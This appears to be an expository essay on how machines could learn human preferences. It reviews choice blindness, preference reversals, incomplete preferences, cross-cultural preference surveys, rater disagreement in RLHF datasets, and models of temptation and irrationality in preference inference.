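The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with their colleagues, tested whether people notice when they get something they didn't choose. Participants picked the more attractive of two women's faces, received the photograph and explained their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Comparisons described in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found no significant difference in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations of real and swapped choices. Researchers call the effect choice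 blindness and have replicated it in several domains. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people may come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspect that many participants notice when their choice is swapped but don't say so. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which then showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but when they later saw all the pairs again, they picked out 84% of the swapped ones. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't report. Ten people never reported a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

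These participants had five seconds to look at each picture and weren't shown a card trick, so the result doesn't show that people in the original experiment also noticed the swap. A machine that learns from explanations has a problem whether people miss the swap or notice it and say nothing. Eight of the ten participants who hadn't mentioned the swap said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen.

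### Preferences that people form when someone asks

Two sensible ways of asking about a preference can also give opposite answers, as the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of €10 and another a 30% chance of €30. Both are worth €9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet when they can have only one, but set a higher price on the riskier bet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the chance of losing.

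Lichtenstein and Slovic found these preference reversals again among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments designed to discredit the effect, but people still reversed their preferences when real money was at stake. Critics have since pointed out that the usual procedure for getting honest prices works only if people value gambles according to expected utility theory, so prices that conflict with choices needn't mean inconsistent preferences. Reversals also become rarer when people repeatedly lose money because of them. The method of asking also matters outside gambling. In six datasets on snack foods, researchers could explain people's choices better by assuming that an attribute's importance changes between rating a snack and choosing one.

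Ana may have had a settled ranking of the bets all along, and one of the questions distorted her answer. In that case her preference was hidden. Or she may have had no ranking until somebody asked, and built a different one for each question. Psychologists call this kind of preference constructed.

People often have to construct a preference when the options are new. Sotala gives the example of American law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. Landowners had no preference about transcontinental flights before anyone could fly. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule made sense because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A machine that had stored only the old rule, without the reasons for it, could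 not have worked that out.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people generally construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their model, a person judges the options by separate standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, weighs those judgements against each other as far as she can, and then decides. If the standards are more stable than the weighing, a machine should try to learn the standards as well as the final choices.

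A learner should treat hidden and constructed preferences differently. If a preference is hidden, each answer is a noisy measurement of it, so more answers help, and a second way of asking can reveal a bias in the first. If it is constructed, repeating one kind of question only gives a more precise estimate of the answers that kind of question produces. Suppose Ana takes the safe bet in 70% of her choices, but gives it the higher price only 30% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns her choices into a utility gap of 0.85 in favour of the safe bet, and her prices into a gap of 0.85 against it. A learner that pooled equal numbers of both would find a gap of zero and conclude that she was indifferent, even though she showed a preference under each method. It would do better to record how it asked each question. When it has to act for her, it could show her the contradiction and let her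 decide.

Questions can also change what people want. Armstrong tries to limit this in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. He observes that people have very few preferences in mind at any moment, but can bring many more to mind when asked. So he proposes estimating what a person would think on hearing one short question, before any other question had influenced them. Some questions would be new, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. When a reader asked whether this would reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, Armstrong answered that it would do a bit of both. He expects some answers to contradict each other, but not at random, so a machine could learn which phrasings lead to which answers.

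### Options that people can't rank

Even with plenty of time and well-designed questions, Ana might not be able to rank every pair of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. Ana may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. The researchers call this a preferential gap and cite experiments as evidence that people have them.

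No utility function can represent such a gap. Suppose somebody offers Ana €100 if she stays. If she had valued staying and leaving exactly equally, she would now prefer to stay. If she still can't rank staying with the €100 against leaving, a utility function would have to give staying and leaving the same number, and give staying with €100 a number higher than staying alone but no higher than leaving, which is impossible.

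A defender of utility functions could say that Ana has a ranking but hasn't worked it out. This is plausible if she doesn't know what rents are like in the other country, but less so if she knows all the relevant facts and still can't say how much security would make up for losing the vote.

Gustafsson, a philosopher, defends complete preferences with a version of the money pump. Suppose Ana can stay and receive €100. She swaps this for leaving, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swaps leaving for staying without the money. She has lost €100 and gained nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply with an argument from another philosopher, Thornley, that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may make the first swap but must then refuse the second. This rule protects her money without forcing her to rank staying and leaving, but she,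 or a machine acting for her, has to remember what she has turned down.

Another reply is that a utility function only needs to be close enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it can be an approximation, and think that people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other within a narrow task. Booking a train, for example, doesn't require anyone to weigh political freedom against money. For harder choices, one of their suggestions is to give each option several scores. Staying might score 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and leaving might score 1 and 8. A machine could then rank one option above another only if it was at least as good on both scores and better on one. The €100 might raise the security score for staying to 2.1, which would rank it above staying without the money but not above leaving. With twenty scores, though, hardly any option would be at least as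 good as another on all of them, so the machine would seldom have a recommendation.

A learner may not detect the gap. If Ana has to choose and picks staying half the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives staying and leaving equal utility, just as it would if she were indifferent. The €100 can be used to test the model. Suppose she chooses staying with the money over staying without it 99 times in 100. The model then predicts that she will also choose staying with the money over leaving 99 times in 100. If she still does so only about half the time, the model is wrong about her, but she may not have a preferential gap. Her feelings about freedom might vary from day to day, making both versions of staying more or less attractive, in which case she would have a complete ranking each day, but not always the same one. An assistant could find out more by offering her an "I can't say" button and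 not recording that answer as a tie.

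## How preferences differ across people, places and times

How much a machine has to learn about each person depends on how much people differ. If nearly everyone had Ana's travel preferences, an assistant could book the train for a stranger and usually be right. If preferences differed mainly between countries, it could use one set of weights for Sweden and another for Peru. But most of the variation researchers have measured is between people in the same country, although some of it arises only because people answer the same question differently on different days.

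### Patience, risk and generosity in 76 countries

The Global Preference Survey covers 80,000 people in countries with about 90% of the world's population. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker et al., 2018) describes how interviewers measured patience by asking people to choose between an imaginary payment today and a larger one in twelve months. The next question offered more for waiting if the person took the money today, and less if they chose to wait. Five such questions narrowed down how much extra money would make each person wait. Other questions asked people to choose between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a larger one, and to say how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate. People also rated their own patience, generosity and willingness to take risks. The researchers chose these questions because the answers had predicted what people did in experiments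 with real money.

The ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and the ten most willing to take risks are all in Africa or the Middle East. But differences between countries account for only 13.5% of the variation in patience, 9.0% in willingness to take risks and 12.3% in altruism. So two people from the same country typically differ in patience about 93% as much as two people picked from the whole world.

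Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, because people don't answer exactly the same way each time. To correct for this, one can divide the country share by the fraction of the variation that is real. When people answer questions like these twice, their answers usually have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, and dividing by that would raise the country share for patience to about a quarter. Even a correlation of 0.33, which Falk and colleagues consider very conservative, would raise it only to 41%.

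Other facts about a person don't add much. Women are less willing to take risks than men in 95% of the countries, but the average difference is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Country, age, gender and self-rated maths ability together explain 17% of the variation in patience and 17% in willingness to take risks, so an assistant that set Ben's weights from these facts would mostly be guessing.

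The survey measures a few broad traits through hypothetical choices, so it doesn't show how much people differ on other things they care about. The reason for a choice isn't always clear from the answers either, since a person who takes the money today may be impatient or may have rent to pay.

### Sharing money and choosing whom to save

Experiments in small communities have found larger differences between groups. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. University students usually offer between 40% and 50%. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected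 only one offer in 21, although most were low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half the money, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates a duty to repay it.

How much people traded in markets and how much their work depended on cooperation outside the family together explained about two thirds of the variation in average offers between societies. Individual traits such as age and wealth explained little. But only a few dozen people played in most of the societies, and an offer depends on expectations as well as generosity. A Machiguenga player who offers a quarter may be no less generous than a student who offers half, if he knows that his neighbours will accept a quarter.

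The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries differed mostly in how strong these preferences were. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Middle Eastern countries.

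The visitors weren't a representative sample, since they found the website themselves and many were young men. The website also gave them no way to say that a car should ignore a person's age. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added an option to treat people equally, and most participants chose it. So the original data may show which way people lean when forced to choose, but not that they want cars to choose by age.

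### What people want from a chatbot

Preference learning for language models depends on tastes that these experiments didn't measure. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about subjects of their choice and rate the replies. Americans in the study would choose even the most popular model's reply only 45% of the time if they saw it beside replies from three other models picked at random. One model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall.

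These figures don't settle how much people differ. If everyone gave the popular model a utility 0.9 higher than the other three, the choice formula from the canteen example would also predict that they chose it 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy, so chance may explain some of the regional shifts. People also asked about different things, but the ratings still differed when the researchers looked at almost identical prompts from different people, such as those asking whether God exists. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, so a broader sample might have differed more.

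The answers offered to raters also limit what a preference dataset can show. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and their preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. A rater who wants a traditional answer can't express that preference if all four answers on the screen are secular.

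Part of the spread in this survey is probably due to chance. The researchers scored a traditional choice 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, then averaged each person's scores over only about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three options would average below 0.35 or above 0.65 about a third of the time, and might look like a mild traditionalist or secularist.

The same team has released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical participant made 67 comparisons. Researchers can therefore study both how people differ over the same answers and what one person tends to choose.

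Raters disagree often in older datasets too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with more than 10,000 pairs of answers. Agreement between raters was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody saw more than a slight difference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

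Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements to find their causes. In one, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and a rater could sensibly prefer either. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear request. They conclude that most disagreement comes from people's tastes rather than from mistakes. However, raters with no firm preference could also waver when two answers differ in length.

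How much disagreement a study finds depends on the task and on how the study counts ties. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers from language models, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared AI-generated research ideas and gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, only one of them called a tie.

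### Telling disagreement from noise

Suppose Ana picks a short answer and Ben picks a long one. They may want different things, or they may both prefer short answers and Ben wasn't paying attention. Asking each of them again can help us tell which is true.

If every rater picks the answer they favour 80% of the time, a rater who judges the same pair of answers twice will make the same choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two different raters will also agree 68% of the time if both favour the short answer, but only 32% of the time if one favours the short answer and the other the long one. If raters are evenly split between the two answers, average agreement across all pairs of raters is 50%.

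| | Same rater, asked twice | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours the short answer | 68% agree | 68% agree |
| Half favour each answer | 68% agree | 50% agree |

People agree with their own repeated judgments more than with each other's, and this is the evidence that their tastes really differ. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because people with the same tastes can still choose inconsistently. If four such raters each chose their shared favourite 80% of the time, at least one would choose the other answer on 59% of pairs. MultiPref also had four raters per pair, so its 39% disagreement rate could in principle come from people with identical tastes.

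In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model would predict this lower rate for answers with nearly equal utilities.

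People aren't fully consistent even within one sitting. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back to talk with four models at once, then rank the models and score each out of 100. Participants gave their top-ranked model their highest score only 68.8% of the time.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how well raters agreed with themselves and with each other when judging how similar two answers were, rather than which was better. When raters saw a pair again in reverse order, they gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Scores from different raters correlated at only 0.47. This suggests that each rater had a stable standard of their own, but 24 repeats is a small sample, and the two measures of agreement aren't directly comparable.

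Some answers may not express any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave seemingly unrelated answers. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) partly defended the public. They found that averaging answers to many questions on a topic makes people's views look much more stable, which suggests that much of the instability came from relying on single questions.

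Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in PRISM and in a dataset about harmful prompts. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those verdicts may not have been noise, since removing any large group of raters would reverse some close votes. Still, the result shows that the values a dataset appears to express can depend on people who don't reliably hold them.

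Repeating a question may not reveal that people interpret it differently. If Ana thinks "helpful" means informative and Ben thinks it means comforting, each may give the same answers every time and still disagree with the other. They might agree completely if asked which response was more informative. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question in such cases, and treating the disagreement as a difference in values only if it remains.

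### How preferences change over time

In the Global Preference Survey, older people are less willing to take risks than younger ones, in rich and poor countries alike. Patience peaks in middle age in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, but declines steadily with age elsewhere. These patterns may not describe how any one person changes, because each person was surveyed only once, in 2012. A 70-year-old in the survey was older than a 20-year-old, but had also grown up in the 1940s and 1950s.

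Surveys that repeat a question over many years can help separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. According to Gallup, 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996, and around 70% did in the early 2020s. Younger generations were more supportive throughout, so support rose partly because they replaced older ones. But support also rose within generations, so many people must have changed their minds.

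People seem to expect to change less in the future than they remember changing in the past. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson report studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how theirs would change over the next ten. People generally recalled more change than people ten years younger predicted. In one study, participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

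Critics have objected that predicting no change can be reasonable even for someone who expects to change. Suppose Ana rates the importance of adventure at 5 out of 10, and thinks it equally likely that she will rate it 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is still 5, so a researcher who compared her two answers would conclude that she expected to stay the same. People may also misremember their past and exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this for personality against a study that had followed people for about ten years, and they argue that the mistake was mainly in the predictions. The concert prices are harder to interpret, because someone may offer less for an old favourite after already seeing it five times.

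Broad wishes about AI have been fairly stable over a shorter period. In 2023, PRISM participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted a language model to behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them their own statements two years later, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47% chose to edit them. The share who wanted personalised guidance rose from 42% to 50%. Daily use of language models among these people rose from 5% to 32% over the same period.

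The 92% may overstate how stable their preferences were. In the choice blindness experiments, people sometimes defended a choice they had never made, so agreeing with one's own old statement is a weak test. People can also keep the same general wish but apply it differently. Someone who asked for "honest" answers in 2023 may still want honesty but now prefer a much blunter chatbot.

### What most people share

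Despite these differences, people agree about a lot. Before talking to any models, the original PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model on a scale from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little variation. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely. A designer could therefore safely assume that a new user wants correct answers, but not that she wants a model to reflect her values.

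The psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his collaborators looked for similarities in people's broader values by surveying people in more than 80 countries about ten basic ones, including security, tradition, achievement, benevolence and self-direction. The values can be arranged in a circle so that people who care a lot about one tend to care about its neighbours as well, and less about those opposite. For example, tradition is next to conformity and security, and roughly opposite stimulation, the wish for novelty and excitement. Roughly the same circle appears in most countries, although neighbouring values sometimes overlap.

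This helps with the first role of preference learning. If Ben says that tradition matters a lot to him, a program can guess that he cares less than most people about novelty, wherever he lives. But the circle doesn't show which values Ben puts first, so the program still has to learn that from him. Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) did find some agreement about priorities, with people in most societies ranking benevolence near the top and power near the bottom.

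Schwartz's surveys ask everyone about the same list of values, so they can't reveal a value that isn't on it. Abstract values are also a rough guide to choices. Falk and colleagues compared their measure of risk taking with a survey question, based on Schwartz's work, about how much people value adventure and an exciting life. Across countries, the correlation was only 0.32.

Geoffrey Miller doubts that an AI could be aligned with humanity in general. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), he imagines a home robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's, and can't please all of them. But he says that most people in most cultures think murder is worse than assault, and assault worse than theft. When a reader remarked that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death, Miller agreed that very few people want this, but pointed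 out that some groups favour human extinction. So even the most basic preferences may be only nearly universal. People who agree that murder is worse than theft can still disagree about whether euthanasia is murder.

### Do tastes differ, or only circumstances?

Stigler and Becker could have accepted nearly all of these findings and still argued that people share the same stable tastes. In their 1977 paper, people use goods, time and skill to produce what they really want, such as the enjoyment of music. Skill grows with practice, so someone who has heard a lot of jazz gets more out of the next concert. Stigler and Becker would say that she hasn't acquired a taste for jazz, as most people would put it, but now needs less time and effort to enjoy it.

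Suppose a jazz concert and a film cost the same, and Ana usually chooses the concert while Ben usually chooses the film. One explanation is that their tastes differ. Ana's utilities are 3 for the concert and 2 for the film, and Ben's are 1.5 and 2. The other explanation is that they have the same utility function:

u(concert) = 1 + h/100 and u(film) = 2,

where h is the number of hours of jazz a person has heard. Ana has heard 200 hours and Ben has heard 50, so the formula gives exactly the same utilities as before. Under either explanation, Ana should choose the concert 73% of the time and Ben 38%. Their choices this month can't show which is right.

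An assistant that only has to book tickets for tonight can ignore the difference. But suppose Ben hears another 100 hours of jazz. The shared formula now gives the concert a utility of 2.5, so he should start to prefer it, while an assistant that had stored his old utilities would keep booking films. The formula also works for new users. If Carla has heard 300 hours of jazz, the assistant can predict, before she has made any choices, that she will love the concert.

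Money, like experience, can change what people choose. If Ana takes €100 today over €130 in a year, she may be impatient, or she may have an overdraft that charges 40% interest. Paying off €100 of the overdraft now would save her €140 in a year, so taking the money today is the better deal however patient she is. If she gets a pay rise and clears the overdraft, she may choose to wait. A savings app that had labelled her impatient would give her bad advice.

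If Stigler and Becker were right and a machine could observe everyone's circumstances, much of the second role would disappear. The machine could learn one utility function from everybody's choices, then look up Ben's income and listening history to work out what he wants.

Prices and incomes can't explain why raters disagree about chatbot answers, since they see the same two answers and pay for neither. Experience can explain some of the disagreement. A physicist and a schoolchild may both want to understand Schrödinger's cat but need different explanations. An example from Zhang and colleagues is harder to explain, in which one grieving person wants comfort from her faith and another wants a secular reply. Stigler and Becker could say that a religious upbringing is also experience. But if everything that has happened to a person counts as experience, it is hard to see what evidence could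 count against their thesis.

Even so, their advice to look first for differences in circumstances is useful to anyone designing a preference learner, because recording that Ana has an overdraft will improve its predictions whether or not people's tastes differ. But an assistant will never know most of what has shaped Ben. It has to infer the effects of what it can't observe from his choices and answers, just as it would have to infer his tastes if they differed from other people's.

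## The first role: learning what people want in general from imperfect choices

An assistant needs some general knowledge before it can use Ben's choices to work out what he wants. It has to know which features of a trip could matter to anyone, and how they combine, since a table may be worth little without a socket. It also has to know how people's wants lead to their actions. Ben may book the night bus because he likes saving money, because he wrongly thinks the train is full, or because he clicked the wrong button. Mistakes are the hardest to learn about, because the assistant has to find them in the same choices it uses to infer preferences.

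### Updating on a choice

Researchers usually weigh the candidate utility functions by Bayesian inference. The observer starts with a prior, which gives each function a probability. A model of choice then gives the probability that a person with that function would do what the observer saw. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(utilities | choice) = P(choice | utilities) × P(utilities) / P(choice).

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose any sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to a person, with a 40% chance of 2, and a stranger takes a cherry sweet over a lemon one. If cherry is worth 2 to her, the Bradley–Terry formula gives her a 73% chance of taking it when lemon is worth 1, and a 50% chance when lemon is worth 2 as well. Weighted by how likely each case is, that comes to 64%.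 If cherry is worth only 1 to her, the same calculation gives 41%. So the probability that cherry is worth 2 to her is now

0.64 × 0.4 / (0.64 × 0.4 + 0.41 × 0.6) = 0.51.

Her choice has raised it from 40% to 51%. If she had also turned down a lime sweet, it would have risen to 56%. If she had taken a bag with a cherry and a lemon sweet over a single lime one, it would have risen to only 45%, because she may have wanted the lemon sweet or just more sweets. If every bag had contained a cherry sweet, it would have stayed at 40%.

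General knowledge of people enters this calculation through the prior and the model of how people choose. If Ana picks the only lunch box with both an aubergine sandwich and a cookie, an observer whose prior reflects that more people love cookies than aubergine will attribute her choice mostly to the cookie. A bad model of how people choose can cause larger errors than a bad prior.

### Temptation and false beliefs

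The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random slips, but not for systematic mistakes like the chess player's repeated blunder. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. A program could predict every time he smokes and still be wrong about what he values.

Their solution is to put the mistakes into the model of choice. One of them is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people care much less about something as soon as they have to wait for it, but hardly notice a further delay when the wait is already long. In the formula, something worth U that arrives after a delay d has a present value of

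U / (1 + kd),

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 per day. Then $100 today is worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Any k above 0.1 gives the same reversal.

Evans and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who discount like this. A naive person expects to keep to her plans, while a sophisticated person knows she won't. Their example is a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop, one beside the shortest route to the café.

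Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, a meal at the café is worth 12, and k is 1 per minute. The nearer doughnut shop is four minutes away and the café is seven. At the start, a doughnut has a value of 6/5, or 1.2, and the café 12/8, or 1.5, so she sets off for the café. After five minutes she reaches the second doughnut shop. A doughnut is now worth the full 6, and the café, still two minutes away, is worth 12/3, or 4. She goes in and buys a doughnut.

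Beth has the same preferences but knows that she would end up with a doughnut if she took Alice's route. A detour that avoids the second shop takes eight minutes and gives the café a value of 12/9, or 1.33, which is still higher than the value of the nearer doughnut shop. So she takes the detour and eats at the café.

Suppose an observer sees only Alice's walk. If she had just wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had been immune to temptation, she would have walked on to the café. So either she was choosing very erratically, or she was naive and gave in. If she was naive, the walk also puts bounds on how much she values the café. If a doughnut is worth 6 to her and k is 1, the café must be worth more than 9.6, because she set off for it, and less than 18, because she stopped for a doughnut.

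That assumes Alice knows the town. She may never have heard of the nearer shop, or she may like the second shop's doughnuts better. Beth's detour also passes a closed noodle shop, so perhaps she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. Evans and colleagues therefore have their program infer beliefs, utilities and impatience together. The best explanation for Beth's walk is that she loves noodles if she was sure the shop was open, but the walk is no evidence of whether she likes them if she knew it was closed. The program can keep all of these explanations and give each a probability.

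They then compared the program's inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the walker knew the town and had eaten at the café before, and these people rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without being given this background. For each walk, the top three kinds of explanation were the same for these people and the program. False beliefs and ordinary tastes ranked above temptation for both.

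In the last experiment, the walker ate doughnuts on two days and took the detour to the café on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café day as noise. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% said the walker preferred the café. With so few people, that is too close to half to show what most people would say. But if they had only counted meals, nearly all should have said doughnuts.

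Getting the model of choice right matters for RLHF too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the learned reward function matches people's real one better when the assumed model is closer to how they actually choose. The paper then tries to bring people's choices closer to a particular model, either by training participants to judge according to it or by rewording the question to nudge them towards it. Rewording had a clear effect only for some models in some settings. This approach could help when a company pays raters to make comparisons, but it can't do much about choices people make in their everyday lives, such as the smoker's.

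### How people read each other's choices

People learn to infer preferences early. In an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997), toddlers watched an adult enjoy broccoli and make a disgusted face at crackers. The 18-month-olds tended to offer her broccoli even though they liked crackers better. Preschool children can also infer preferences from statistics. If someone keeps picking a kind of toy that is rare in the box, they conclude that she likes it. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reviews this research and builds on the model in *The Child as Econometrician*, by Christopher Lucas and colleagues (2014). That model accounts for several such findings with one assumption borrowed from economics, that children expect people to pick whatever has the most utility for them.

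Jern and his colleagues tested a similar model on adults in much more detail. They gave students 47 cards, each showing the bags of sweets someone could choose from and the bag they chose. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. The Bayesian model's order correlated at 0.98 with the students' average order, although the researchers hadn't fitted the model to their answers.

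A rival model used ten rules of thumb, such as counting the sweets a person had turned down. Its correlation averaged 0.77 on cards the researchers had not used to fit it. When other students judged choices between electric shocks instead of sweets, the Bayesian model's correlation fell to 0.90, and for 21 of 39 students a single rule of thumb did better. So the Bayesian model describes people's judgements well on average, but some people seem to use shortcuts, especially when all the options are unpleasant.

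Another of their experiments suggests that people don't expect each other to choose perfectly. Thirty participants compared pairs of people who had made choices. In some pairs, one person had made the same choice more often than the other. Participants took the repeated choice as stronger evidence of a preference. If they had thought that everyone always takes the best option, they would have learned nothing new from the repeats.

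People also infer preferences from how long others take to decide, which most preference learners ignore. A single choice shows which option someone prefers but reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. A faster decision suggests a stronger preference. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) found that observers could use decision speed to learn about others' social preferences, meaning how they weigh their own gains against other people's. An assistant could record how long Ana takes to choose between the train and the flight, but it would need some way to distinguish hesitation from an interruption such as a phone call.

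Agreement with human judges is only indirect evidence that an inference is right, partly because people project their own tastes onto others. Jern and colleagues mention a study by Yesim Orhun and Oleg Urminsky (2013) in which people's opinions of political candidates influenced their guesses about what others thought of those candidates, even when the others had voted differently. Evans and his colleagues hoped that the field would find another standard, but it is hard to find one in behaviour alone.

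### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R describes what she wants. The planner p turns what she wants into what she does, and contains all her skill, biases and bad habits. Together they produce a policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation:

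p(R) = π.

They then give the observer a huge advantage by assuming that it already knows the whole policy. It can predict everything Ana would ever do, so watching her for longer can't help. It still can't tell what she wants, as her lunches show:

| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Curry most, a sandwich least | Takes what she likes most | Curry |
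| Anti-rational | A sandwich most, curry least | Takes what she likes least | Curry |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Curry |

The three explanations also predict the same choice from every other menu. If the canteen runs out of curry, all three predict that Ana will buy soup. In general, any pair of planner and reward function has an opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse, so the behaviour is the same. The indifferent explanation is even more flexible, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π works with any reward function. Ana's behaviour therefore can't rule any of them out.

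This is much worse than the ambiguity in the till records, because adding 100 to every utility left Ana's ranking of the lunches unchanged, while the anti-rational explanation reverses it. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem to show how bad the consequences could be. Whatever a machine does on Ana's behalf, there is a reward function consistent with her behaviour under which the machine loses at least half the most it could lose under any reward function.

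The sweets example shows the same problem in Bayesian terms. Suppose the observer thinks the stranger is equally likely to be rational or anti-rational. If cherry is worth 2 to her, she takes it 64% of the time if she is rational and 36% of the time if she is anti-rational, an average of 50%. If cherry is worth 1, the figures are 41% and 59%, which also average 50%. She is equally likely to take cherry whether it is worth 1 or 2, so seeing her choice leaves the probability that it is worth 2 at 40%. Evans and his colleagues' program avoids this problem only because its prior includes only people who are trying, more or less clumsily, to get what they want.

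When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't help us infer what people want from their choices when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program, the measure Yudkowsky used for human values. The result is surprising because we would expect the rule to exclude strange explanations, such as that a woman always buys the lunch she hates.

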